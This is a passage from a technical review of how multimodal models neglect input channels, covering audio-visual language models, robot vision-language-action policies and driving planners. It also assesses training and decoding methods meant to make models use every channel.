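Qwen3-Omni could take in speech and still fail to compare it with the picture. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to write down the speech, about 9% of the words differed from those of a dedicated speech recogniser. Giving it a written transcript didn't help it spot mismatches, and its accuracy with one was 53%. People make this kind of comparison when they decide whether a sight and a sound have a common cause. Gemini's score shows that some models can make it too, at least when the speech and the picture come from different videos.

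In two other tasks, the speech misled the models about the picture. When the researchers removed the sound, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 84.9% on whether an object was visible, and from 74.3% to 87.1% on whether an event was visible. The invented events combined an action from the speech with an object from the picture, or the reverse. The event task has a flaw, however, because Qwen3-Omni scored 80.3% on it with no picture. Many of the invented events must have been unlikely enough to reject without the picture.

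Timing was harder still. When asked whether the cook was describing something happening at that moment, the open models all scored between 50% and 51%, and Gemini scored 85%. When the options were past, present and future, Gemini scored 54% and the open models did no better than guessing. Neither channel dominates in these tasks, and since Qwen3-Omni could identify fairly accurately when the speech began and ended, the difficulty again seems to lie in connecting speech and picture.

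### Emotions in the face and the voice

Faces and voices can also suggest different emotions. In *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n 7,442 short clips of actors expressing one of six emotions. Each model classified every clip once with the face and voice, once with the face and silence, and once with the voice and blank frames.

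When the models had both the face and the voice, they made much the same kinds of error as with the face alone. This was clearest in Gemma 3n, whose wrong answers were overwhelmingly "neutral" when it had only the voice. That pattern almost disappeared when it also had the face. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that video suppresses the sound instead of combining with it.

A model that weighted both channels correctly could produce the same pattern. If the voice carries little information, "neutral" is a reasonable answer from the voice alone, and the model should rely on the face when it is available. The study compares error patterns in diagrams without measuring how similar they are, and it doesn't report how accurate the models were with each channel. Without those accuracies, readers can't work out how much weight the models should have given the voice.

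About ten people rated the emotion in each clip from the face alone, from the voice alone and from both. If adding the voice changes people's ratings of certain clips but not a model's answers, the model is probably missing something in the voice on those clips.

### When people miss the sound

The outcome partly resembles human visual dominance. In the recent experiments on the Colavita effect, people missed the sound on 3% to 13% of trials. Qwen2.5-Omni's score for sound fell by more than half on the swapped clips.

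Those numbers measure different things. People in the Colavita task are scored on whether they press the right key for a brief signal under time pressure, while models describe a clip with several sounds and have no time limit. People in those experiments left sounds out, but the models also reported sounds that weren't there. The similarity is only in the outcome, so it gives no reason to think that late layers in a network do what the brain does when two responses compete.

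A fair comparison would ask people to watch the swapped clips and describe what they see and hear. The two human raters in the study by Selvakumar and colleagues scored the written descriptions without watching the clips, so there is no human result on the same task.

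## Robots and vehicles that ignore an instruction or a sensor

Robot training data makes it easy for a policy to neglect its instructions. To collect demonstrations, a human operator usually repeats one task many times in one scene. Lian and colleagues give the example of recordings in which a cabinet almost always means "open the cabinet" and a bottle almost always means "pick up the bottle". Most scenes allow many other tasks, but the demonstrations cover only a few, so the policy learns to associate the scene with those few.

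Robot demonstrations also contain far fewer instructions than images. *APT* (2026) points out that a demonstration of T steps contains T pairs of image and movement but only one instruction. *LA4VLA* (2026) puts the number of pairs at hundreds or even thousands. Both papers say this imbalance leads policies to act on vision alone. It can't be the whole explanation, because every LIBERO demonstration has the same imbalance, and policies follow instructions very well on some LIBERO tasks.

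### What removing the instruction costs

LIBERO has four main task suites, which differ in how well the scene predicts the task. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, while each Object task has its own arrangement of objects. The Spatial tasks share one goal and differ in where the objects start. The Long tasks have several steps.

Fang and colleagues, who created the LIBERO-CF tests of changed instructions, also ran trained policies on the ordinary tasks with the instruction removed. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.9% to 10.0% on Goal, but only from 98.4% to 98.2% on Object. Dividing each drop by the original success rate, as in the conditional utilization rate, gives relative losses of about 0.90 on Goal and 0.002 on Object.

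| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, with → without | Relative loss | π0.5, with → without | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97.9% → 10.0% | 0.90 | 98.0% → 10.2% | 0.90 |
| Object | 98.4% → 98.2% | 0.002 | 98.2% → 56.6% | 0.42 |
| Spatial | 97.6% → 83.2% | 0.15 | 98.8% → 68.2% | 0.31 |
| Long | 94.5% → 85.0% | 0.10 | 92.4% → 71.6% | 0.23 |

OpenVLA-OFT's relative loss averages 0.29 across the four suites, but that average is a poor summary of any one of them. The 10% on Goal is the score a policy would get by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time.

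Lian and colleagues also used 24 tabletop tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated household, to test a policy trained without instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions. With 50 trials per task, a difference that small could be due to chance.

They also trained both policies on two large collections of real robot recordings. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, but 0.13 is about 60% higher, so the instructions did help to predict movements in this more varied data. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded in simulated scenes that looked unlike the recordings. Lian and colleagues treat this failure as their key evidence for a visual shortcut. It is weak evidence that ordinary policies ignore language, since the policy trained with instructions succeeded in 55.2%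 of trials in the same scenes.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

LIBERO-CF has 50 tasks, each giving a feasible new instruction in a LIBERO scene. On average, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's old task in 60.9%. The figures were 9.6% and 45.0% for π0, and 0.4% and 78.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

Part of the problem is a lack of skill. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials, more than twice as often as it completed the task. It had little or no training on these tasks in these scenes, so in some failures it was probably attempting the right task.

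The old target also seems to attract the arm. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the scenes based on the Spatial suite, the three policies touched the newly named object in 64.4% of trials on average, up from 39.0%, and their success rate doubled from 20% to 40%. But removing any object leaves fewer wrong ones to choose from. Removing a different object instead would show how much of the gain comes from the old target.

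Xie and Alanwar compared suites directly in 21,350 simulated episodes with OpenVLA-OFT. They kept the scene the same, gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible there, and recorded which task it completed. The robot completed the new task in 97% of Goal episodes but in only 0% to 1% of Object episodes, where it completed the original task 97% to 100% of the time. A single policy trained on all four suites completed the new task in 98% of Goal episodes and 0% of Object episodes, so separate training runs don't explain the difference.

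This comparison changes two things. The robot needed its instructions during training on Goal but not on Object. It had also practised every requested task in the test scene on Goal, but none of them in the test scene on Object. The 97% could therefore come from a policy that treats ten sentences as ten labels, although the robot did equally well when the researchers paraphrased them.

Garbled instructions give cleaner evidence because they don't ask for a task the policy hasn't practised. With gibberish or an empty instruction, the policy completed the intended task in only 10% to 13% of Goal episodes. It fell back on a default, such as turning on the stove, which was sometimes the intended task. On Object, it still succeeded in 97% to 100% of episodes when given gibberish. These results fit the view that a policy relies on its instructions as much as its training required, though the coloured-tag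 experiment showed that other factors matter too.

π0.5, a second kind of policy, also obeyed new instructions in 97% of episodes on Goal, but on Object it completed the new task in 28%, the old task in 30% and neither in 42%. The same demonstrations can therefore lead one policy to ignore the instruction entirely and another to be influenced by it too weakly to complete the new task reliably.

Rates like these depend a good deal on the test. In similar tests with scenes from the Object suite, Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 completed the newly requested task in 5.8% of trials, and Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported 11.5% in *Encoded but Not in Control*. Xie and Alanwar found a much higher rate, 28%, possibly because the studies requested different objects. In all three studies, π0.5 usually failed to follow the new instruction.

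### Why a readable instruction may not decide the movement

Jiang and colleagues trained probes on the network's internal states for the instruction tokens. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, even in policies that usually reach for the old one. This isn't very informative, because those tokens already contain the object's name. A more interesting result is that states for the same object tended to cluster together before training on robot data, whereas many clustered by scene afterwards.

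They also used attention to estimate what share of the input to π0.5's movements came from the instruction. The share was about 26% to 28% on LIBERO and 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for robots with two arms. Yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and RoboTwin. The estimated share is therefore a poor guide to how much a policy uses its instructions.

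*When Listening Becomes Easier* used interventions instead, blocking attention to visual features that identify the task. In the early layers, these features shift the network's planned movement towards the familiar task. Later layers shift it back towards the instruction in some models but not in others.

### Words that trigger a stored movement

In the opposite failure, the instruction triggers a movement learned in training and the robot barely checks where the object is. Zhang and colleagues recorded where six VLAs first closed the gripper when asked for a different object in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the old target's position. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene. The object was no longer there, which may explain why π0.5 so often completed neither task.

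When an object was moved, the other five policies almost always went to its old position. π0.5 also did this, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes, or 29 by a stricter count.

Success depended heavily on how far the object had moved. In scenes from the Goal suite, π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm and 24% of those that had moved further. π0 reached 42.5% of the nearest group and none of the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policies use the instruction to send the arm to a familiar place, then use the camera images to correct its path over the last stretch.

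*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which robots had to pick up either a red or a blue object, with one placed above the other. During training, the word "red" had been paired with a downward movement. The researchers then put the red object on top. GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly in 100% of trials when the instruction used "top" or "bottom", but in only 5% when it used "red" and 5% when it used "blue".

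A policy that ignored the instruction and always picked up one of the two objects would average 50% over "red" and "blue". Scoring 5% on both means that the words strongly influenced the policy, but the arm nearly always went to the wrong object. This would be expected if the policy had learned "red" as a direction instead of a colour. The image, which would have shown where the red object was, lacked influence.

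The other two policies failed differently. Being-H0.5 favoured the upper object regardless of the instruction, scoring 100% for "top" and 30% for "bottom". π0.5 scored between 35% and 70% and often stopped moving. The researchers suspect that the word "red" pulled the arm down while the picture pulled it up, and that the two signals cancelled out, but they didn't test this.

Robots can also memorise sequences of steps. The same study trained robots to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When the instruction asked for fries and then a drink, the success rate was 0% to 15%, compared with 40% to 75% for the sequences they had practised. The robots tended to begin with the burger, which had come first in every demonstration. They also misjudged their progress. In training, when one burger was left on the table, the robot had already packed the other and the next step was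 to pack the fries. When an episode began with only one burger, the robots skipped it and reached for the fries.

### From simulation to real robots

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, and physical robots may behave differently. In the most direct comparison, Jiang and colleagues asked for a different object in simulated LIBERO-Object scenes and in six real scenes, and recorded which object each robot clearly went for and which task it completed.

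| Policy | Setting | Went for new object | Completed new task | Went for old object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The results are remarkably close, so the failure is clearly not a side effect of simulated graphics or physics.

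Fang and colleagues' results on a real robot are less uniform. They trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative, or none when the alternatives involved unfamiliar objects. They then ran ten trials per instruction on a Franka arm. Across 14 alternative instructions in seven scenes, the arm attempted the heavily demonstrated task instead of the instructed one in 29 of 140 trials (21%).

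More than half of those errors came from one scene with three identical white cups. The robot went for the practised middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to pick up the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to pick up the right one. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, it reached for the practised Coke only once in 20 trials. It apparently had much more trouble with words for positions than with the names of different-looking objects.

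Some other errors don't fit the shortcut explanation. In a scene with three cans of corn, the practised one stood on the table, another on a plate and the third in a bowl. The robot mixed up the plate and the bowl in 7 of 20 trials but never went for the practised can. This looks more like poor understanding of the instruction than a visual shortcut, although Fang and colleagues present it as further evidence of shortcuts.

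The difference between 21% and 81% for the same kind of policy probably comes more from training data and the choice of tasks than from hardware. Fang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations of each alternative. With no demonstrations, the robot never succeeded in putting a cup in a basket, and with two it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. For the right-hand cup, two demonstrations raised success only from 0 to 2 of 10. Real robots can clearly make the same errors as simulated ones, but a rate measured in one laboratory is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

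### Joint positions and cameras

A robot can also neglect its cameras and rely on its joint readings, which tell it where its arm is. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes real-world trials in which a robot running π0.5 had to put a lemon and a mangosteen into a basket. When the mangosteen was missing, the robot packed the lemon and then closed its gripper where the mangosteen should have been. When the lemon was already in the basket at the start, the robot often froze.

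The researchers attribute both errors to the joint readings. With the lemon already packed, the picture shows a half-finished task, while the arm's resting position suggests that the task hasn't begun. This explanation is plausible, but the study gives no error rates, and the trials changed the fruit without changing the joint readings. A policy that had memorised the order of events from its images could make the same mistakes.

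*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) gives stronger evidence by removing the joint readings. This raised average success on real robots from 0% to 85% when the height differed from training, and from 6% to 64% when the horizontal position did. A policy with joint readings can replay the path it learned, which works only if everything stays where it was, while a policy without them has to use its cameras to find the object.

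A robot with a poorer view might still need joint readings. The policy that improved without them used two wide-angle wrist cameras that showed everything relevant to the task, and it expressed movements relative to the hand's current position.

There is less evidence about policies that use one camera and neglect another. Xie and Alanwar found that heavily degrading the camera images cut OpenVLA-OFT's success at following new instructions on Goal from 97% to 11%, so the images clearly matter overall. Zhang and colleagues examined the two cameras in π0.5 separately. Attention from the object's name to the object stayed high in the main camera's image even when the gripper was far away. Attention from the action tokens fell with distance, particularly in the wrist camera's image. These results are consistent with the policy using the main camera to find the object and the wrist camera to guide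 the final approach, but attention to an image is weak evidence that the policy uses it. A direct test would replace one camera's image with a picture from another scene and leave the other camera's image unchanged.

### Driving by the car's own speed

End-to-end driving planners turn camera images and other sensor data directly into a path for the car. They also receive the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", which researchers call the ego status. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded drive, and the score depends on how close the path is to the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls a simulated car, so each decision affects what it faces next.

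The first warning came from AD-MLP, a small network that used the ego status and the car's past path but no cameras. On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, it scored about as well as planners with cameras. Li, Yu and colleagues showed in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) that even the past path was unnecessary. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) summarises their result as showing that removing the perception input left the standard scores almost unchanged.

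This is partly because about 75% of nuScenes, according to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), is simple straight driving, where the car's current speed predicts its path over the next few seconds very well. The same study also tested VAD, a planner that does have cameras, and found that setting its speed input to zero increased the error in its planned path by more than 800%.

This is clear evidence that the speed input dominates, but not necessarily that VAD neglects its cameras. A speedometer is normally very reliable, so a good planner should give it a lot of weight, and an input of zero is false information rather than missing information. The camera input couldn't correct an obviously wrong speed, but to show neglect, the researchers would have to keep the speed correct and change the road.

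Planners built on language models may be more prone to this weakness. *OmniDrive* (2025) found that large language models overfit more easily to the ego status. That finding concerns the planners' scores with and without the ego status, so we can't infer from it what such a planner does when a camera is blurred or fails, which matters more for safety.

### Driving from memories of the road

Later benchmarks tried to close this loophole. NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed. It then simulates four seconds of the proposed path and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. A simple network that uses only the ego status scores 66.4 out of 100, well below the best planners that use cameras.

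In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found another way for a planner to do well without current camera input. They replaced the camera input of a planner called DrivoR with stored encodings of images from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These encodings contain the layout of the road and perhaps how busy it usually is, but nothing about the cars, pedestrians or traffic lights there now. They tested this version on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer routes and staged encounters with other traffic.

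| What the planner receives | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 2.4% |
| Ego status and memories | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Ego status and cameras | 93.7 | 30.5% |

Replacing the cameras with memories gives a relative loss of about 0.03 on NAVSIM and 0.69 on Bench2Drive.

The planner can avoid collisions it can't foresee on NAVSIM because each test starts from a moment in a real drive. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner can infer from the falling speed that it should keep braking, and its memory of a crossing ahead supports that inference. The planner also drives more cautiously, and a slower car meets fewer other vehicles over four seconds. On Bench2Drive, every route begins with the car standing still, so the starting speed gives the planner no such clue, and the successful routes lasted 79 seconds on average.

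A long test isn't enough by itself. On another closed-loop benchmark, HUGSIM-nuScenes, drives lasted up to 56 seconds, but the memory version scored 32.2 and the camera version 36.4. The scenarios came from only 12 routes, most of them straight, so the car rarely had to react to other road users.

The high NAVSIM score is better evidence about the benchmark than about the ordinary planner, as was the score of the text-only model that beat the radiologists. There is some evidence that DrivoR reacts to traffic when it has cameras. In 21 safety tests with extra road users inserted into the scene, DrivoR scored 53.8 with cameras, 39.2 with only the ego status and 28.1 with memories. The memories made the planner worse here, presumably because it drove more confidently along a road that was no longer clear.

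### Copying the previous action

A planner or robot that receives its own recent movements can also learn to repeat them. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute, for 3 seconds, and cruises the rest of the time. At ten decisions a second, a program that always repeats the driver's last decision is wrong only at the two moments when the driver switches, so it is right 598 times out of 600, or 99.7% of the time. If it controlled a real car, it would repeat its own last decision, so once cruising it would never brake.

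A planner with this habit can score well in open-loop tests because the recording keeps supplying the human driver's latest movement. In closed-loop driving, the planner's own errors become part of its history. *AutoE2E* (2026) reports a possible example with its planner for the open-source Autoware project. When the planner took control in five simulated scenes, it had no collisions but left the road in four within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds.

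The developers plan to rerun the test with the planner's motion history set to zero, and to train it to depend less on that history. Until they do, copying is only a possible explanation, since small steering errors that build up could also take a car off the road. They later plan to run a test car in German city traffic. All the driving results so far come from recordings and simulators, so none are yet comparable to the trials on real robot arms.

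## Ways to make a model use every channel

The remedy for channel neglect depends on where the information gets lost. If using a channel didn't help the model perform better in training, new data or a different training method can change that. If the trained model processes the channel but its output barely depends on it, engineers can strengthen the channel's effect without retraining. Both approaches have produced gains, though the largest come from a few tasks. Both can also make a model rely on a channel too much.

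### Data in which the channel matters

The most direct remedy is to change the data so that the model can no longer infer the answer from the other channels alone, as Goyal and colleagues did with their paired photographs. For a robot, this means using several instructions for the same scene. If a scene has four equally common tasks, a policy that ignores the instruction will attempt the right one only a quarter of the time. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting such ambiguous scenes, but note that re-recording or relabelling existing robot data on a large scale is expensive.

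*CAST* (2025) adds counterfactual labels to existing recordings. These labels are instructions for other things the robot could have done in the same scene. The paper compares two policies that differ only in whether they trained with the extra labels. In navigation, the policy without them largely ignored language. It could still "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding collisions is almost enough for that, but it struggled to find a particular object. When a table held several plausible targets, it often wavered between them, for example between putting something in a pot and putting it on a cloth. The policy with the extra labels succeeded twice as often on these tabletop tasks.

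A few real demonstrations can also help a lot. In Fang and colleagues' trials on a real robot arm, two demonstrations of each of four alternative tasks raised π0.5's successes from 3 to 22 out of 40.

However, new data removes only the shortcuts its collectors thought of. In a set of scenes with four tasks each, one task may still be far more common than the rest, or one object may always be the target.

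### Withholding a channel at random

Another common idea is to blank out one channel in randomly chosen training examples, so the model has to learn from the others. The mammogram researchers got better results when they withheld one of the two views this way.

Randomly removing the instruction during training can backfire with robots. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way, then applied a form of guidance explained below. In one group of LIBERO-CF tasks, the arm touched the named object in 9.5% of trials, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary policy. It completed the scene's old task in 86.5% of trials, up from 56.9%. The guidance didn't cause the worse results, because it raised the rate of touching the named object to 52.0% when applied to a normally trained policy.

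A likely reason is that the training withheld instructions, the channel the policy already neglected. Every example without an instruction rewards the policy for guessing the task from the scene, which is the shortcut the training was meant to remove. Withholding vision, the dominant channel, makes more sense, but a robot can't practise picking up a cup without camera images.

### Slowing down the leading channel

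Gradient modulation changes how fast each encoder learns. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, introduced the best-known version, OGM. It applies to late-fusion classifiers, whose last layer adds a score from the sound features to a score from the picture features. Each half can therefore make a prediction of its own. For every batch of training examples, OGM takes these steps:

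1. Find the probability that each half alone gives to the correct label, and add these up over the batch.
2. Divide the sound's total by the picture's to get the sound's ratio, ρ. The picture's ratio is 1/ρ.
3. Calculate a coefficient k for each encoder from its own ratio: k = 1 − tanh(α × ρ) if ρ is above 1, and k = 1 otherwise.
4. Update each encoder: new weights = old weights − learning rate × k × gradient.

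The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and α sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the sound half gives the correct label an average probability of 0.8 and the picture half gives it 0.5. The sound's ratio is 1.6, so with α = 0.5 its coefficient is 1 − tanh(0.8), or about 0.34. The sound encoder's updates shrink to about a third of their normal size, while the picture encoder's updates stay at full size. This leaves more error for the picture encoder to learn from.

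The rule slows the leading encoder too abruptly. At a ratio of exactly 1, both encoders take full steps, but at 1.01 the leading encoder's step drops to about 0.53 of its full size. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) presents a later version that uses ρ − 1 instead of ρ, so the slowdown fades as the channels approach balance.

Smaller steps also reduce the random variation that comes from training on small batches. This variation often helps a network do well on new examples, so Peng and colleagues add random noise of about the same size back into the updates. The method with this added noise is called OGM-GE.

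### Speeding up the lagging channel

Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, boost the weaker channel instead. They argue that earlier attempts to do so failed because they judged weakness from the joint network's own outputs, which the stronger channel dominates. Their method attaches a linear probe to each encoder, without letting the probe change the encoder. Every 20 steps, the probes train on half of a batch and take a test on the other half. A running average of the test scores gives each channel's accuracy P. Then

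weakness = (best P − this channel's P) / (best P − worst P + ε)

boost = 1 + α × weakness, up to a maximum of 2

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method smooths the boost over time and multiplies the encoder's gradient by it. If the probes score 0.60 for sound and 0.35 for the picture, the picture's weakness is 1, and with α = 0.75 the picture encoder takes steps 1.75 times as large.

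Vo and colleagues say that the boost disappears as the channels approach balance, but with two channels it fades only when the gap between them is about as small as ε. At 0.60 and 0.59, for example, the weakness is still practically 1 and the boost is still 1.75.

They reran OGM-GE and their own method with the same encoders and training schedule. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

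| Data set | Joint training | OGM-GE | Probe-guided boost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (acted emotions) | 61.59 | 69.14 | 62.72 | 71.45 |
| AVE (events in video) | 86.54 | 86.96 | 87.41 | 87.23 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions) | 79.05 | 77.25 | 79.17 | 77.33 |
| CMU-MOSI (sentiment) | 72.42 | 72.68 | 71.89 | 72.60 |
| CH-SIMS (sentiment) | 70.42 | 72.47 | 69.80 | 72.43 |
| Sarcasm (posts with images) | 82.40 | 81.81 | 82.44 | 81.76 |

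With OGM-GE and the boost together, the model scored 71.45% on CREMA-D, 9.86 points above joint training. OGM-GE alone accounts for 7.55 of those points, and the boost added the other 2.31. In a larger comparison, with 15 runs of each version, the boost added 1.60 points. A probe gives good evidence that the picture encoder improved. It scored 9.41 points higher on that encoder's features than after ordinary joint training, while the score for sound fell by only 0.81 points.

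Elsewhere the effects are small, and some are negative. The combined method's worst result was 4.56 points below joint training, on AVE when the encoders started from random weights and had only about 4,000 training examples. Both encoders were badly undertrained, so slowing either one down made the results worse.

Such methods also face an obstacle on large models. The popular optimizer Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it mostly cancels the effect of multiplying a gradient by a constant. Vo and colleagues saw gains mainly with plain gradient descent. The robot policies and audio-visual language models in the next two examples were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

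### Rewarding movements that fit the instruction

LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose for robots, changes the training objective instead of the gradients. The idea is to reward the policy when the instruction makes the right movement more likely:

reward = log [P(movement | image, instruction) / P(movement | image)]

If the right movement has a probability of 0.9 with the instruction and 0.3 without it, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the instruction makes no difference, the reward is zero.

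To get both probabilities from one network, they add 64 learned tokens, and only these pass information to the part of the network that plans movements. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens. When the order is image, learned tokens, instruction, the learned tokens depend on the image alone. When the instruction comes before them, they depend on both. The full objective is

total loss = 0.7 × movement error with the instruction + 0.3 × movement error without it − 0.1 × reward

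The reward term used in training differs from this idea. By Bayes' rule, the intended reward equals the log-probability of the instruction given the image and the movement, minus its log-probability given the image alone. In place of the movement, LangForce uses the learned tokens from the pass in which they depend only on the image, so they can't hold any information about the instruction that isn't already in the image. LangForce also holds the second log-probability fixed during each update. The term therefore trains the model to predict the instruction from the image and doesn't directly reward movements that depend on the instruction.

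The method still works better than the ordinary policy. In simulated scenes that looked unlike the training recordings, it raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%, while the learned tokens alone raised it to 57.5%. On the RoboCasa tasks, the rate rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On a real arm trained on four vegetables in one scene, the method succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy. With a block of an unfamiliar colour, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2.

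Predicting instructions may help by preserving the model's language skills. After robot training, the LangForce policy could still hold a coherent conversation, but the ordinary policy could not. A success required both choosing the right object and grasping it, so the success rates don't show how much of the gain came from better use of the instruction. Testing LangForce with new instructions in familiar scenes would measure that more directly.

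### Teaching a model to describe what it heard

Preference training gives a model pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Baid and colleagues start from a standard version called direct preference optimization, or DPO:

loss = −log σ(β × [gain of preferred response − gain of rejected response])

A response's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β limits how far the model drifts from the original.

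Simple preference pairs don't teach a model to listen. If the preferred answer for a clip of a barking dog is "a dog barks", the model can learn to give that answer by looking. Audio-Contrastive Preference Optimization, or ACPO, avoids this with swapped sound tracks and two kinds of pairs:

- **Attribution pairs.** The model receives a video with another clip's sound and has to describe what it hears. It should prefer a description of the actual sound to a description of the picture.
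- **Sensitivity pairs.** The text stays the same and the sound changes. A description of the original clip should be more probable with the original sound than with a swapped one.

Baid and colleagues built the pairs from 5,000 clips and combined them with more conventional pairs. For their main model, VideoLLaMA2, they trained only the connector that converts sound features into tokens, which took about three hours on one chip. ACPO raised accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound from 74.0% to 79.9%, while ordinary DPO reached 76.0%. On swapped clips, the model's descriptions of the sound also matched a reference more closely, with the score rising from 13.1 to 30.6. When a video of frogs had the sound of a woman speaking and a cat miaowing, the other versions reported croaking, while the ACPO version described the woman and the cat.

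Part of the gain on AVHBench came from answering "yes" less often. The model reported fewer sounds that weren't there, but the share of real sounds it confirmed fell from 88.5% to 82.8%. The swapped clips are better evidence, because a model can't correctly describe a substituted sound just by being more cautious. Its score on the swapped clips was still well below the 43.6 it reached on clips with their original sound.

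The training can also go too far. When Baid and colleagues used only sensitivity pairs, the model answered questions about the picture less accurately than the original model did. The full method avoided this drop on AVHBench, though the model's descriptions of pictures became slightly worse. Every version, including the one trained with the full method, missed a brief clink of coins, and training a model to rely more on sound can't help if its encoder never picked the sound up.

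### Amplifying a channel in a finished model

Contrastive decoding needs no training. It runs a model twice, once with the real picture and once with a corrupted one, and combines the scores for each possible next word:

new score = (1 + α) × score with picture − α × score with corrupted picture

In the blue banana example, suppose "blue" scores 2.0 and "yellow" 2.5 with the original picture, so the model would answer "yellow". With the corrupted picture, "blue" scores 0.5 and "yellow" 3.0. With α = 1, the new scores are 3.5 for "blue" and 2.0 for "yellow", so the answer changes to "blue".

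Jung and colleagues extend this to video with sound in their method AVCD. It runs the model with both channels, with each one partly masked, and with both partly masked. When the video and the sound have the same strength setting α, the formula is

new score = (2 + 2α) × both + video masked + sound masked − 2α × both masked

On AVHBench, accuracy rose from 78.05% to 81.95% for VideoLLaMA2 and from 60.00% to 66.83% for video-SALMONN. A direct extension of the simpler method, which adds noise to the inputs, cut VideoLLaMA2's accuracy to 62.44%. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/205, so the test appears to have had only 205 questions, and VideoLLaMA2's gain amounts to eight more correct answers. The researchers chose α using 100 examples from each data set.

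The formula amplifies less than it seems to. If picture and sound each add a separate amount to a word's score, measured from the score with both masked, AVCD multiplies each amount by (3 + 2α)/4. This doubles the amounts at α = 2.5, the setting for AVHBench. At α = 0.5, the setting for a benchmark about musical performances, the amounts stay the same, and accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

### Guidance for robots

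Fang and colleagues apply the same idea to movements in Counterfactual Action Guidance, or CAG:

guided movement = movement without instruction + w × (movement with instruction − movement without instruction)

Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary policy, and a larger w amplifies any difference the instruction makes. Contrastive decoding has the same form, with w = 1 + α.

Suppose the usual cup is 10 cm to the left of the gripper and the requested cup is 6 cm to the right. Without an instruction, the policy plans to move 10 cm left. With the instruction, it plans to move 2 cm left, so the instruction shifts the plan by only 8 of the 16 cm needed to reach the requested cup.

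| w | Planned movement | Distance from the requested cup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cm left | 8 cm |
| 1.5 | 2 cm right | 4 cm |
| 2 | 6 cm right | 0 cm |
| 3 | 14 cm right | 8 cm |

Too much guidance makes the robot overshoot the cup. Fang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off and settled on w = 1.5 for π0.5 and w = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, a model that relies more on the scene.

The movement without an instruction can come from the same policy with the instruction deleted, which needs no extra training, or from a second policy trained on images alone. With a second policy, π0.5 touched the named object in 46.3% of LIBERO-CF trials, up from 30.8%, and completed the requested task in 21.7%, up from 13.2%. Using the same policy for both movements gave smaller gains: 9.7 points instead of 15.5 for touching the object, and 3.6 instead of 8.5 for completing the task.

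Most of the problem remains. Even with the second policy, π0.5 failed at the requested task in almost four out of five trials and completed the old task in 36.2%, down from 60.9%. If it rarely completed both tasks, the share of trials in which it completed neither rose from about 26% to 42%. Guidance can stop a model from repeating an old task without enabling it to do a new one. This is clearer with OpenVLA-OFT, whose completion of the old task fell from 78.6% to 41.0% while its success at the new one rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

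Results on a real arm were better, with average gains of 9.4 points in touching the right object and 17.2 in success. In trials that varied the number of demonstrations of the alternatives, guidance raised successes out of 40 from 3 to 8 with no demonstrations, from 8 to 20 with one of each, and from 22 to 30 with two. One demonstration of each with guidance therefore worked about as well as two without it. Guidance increased the delay per batch of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and memory use nearly doubled when a second policy was running.

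### Balance is the wrong target

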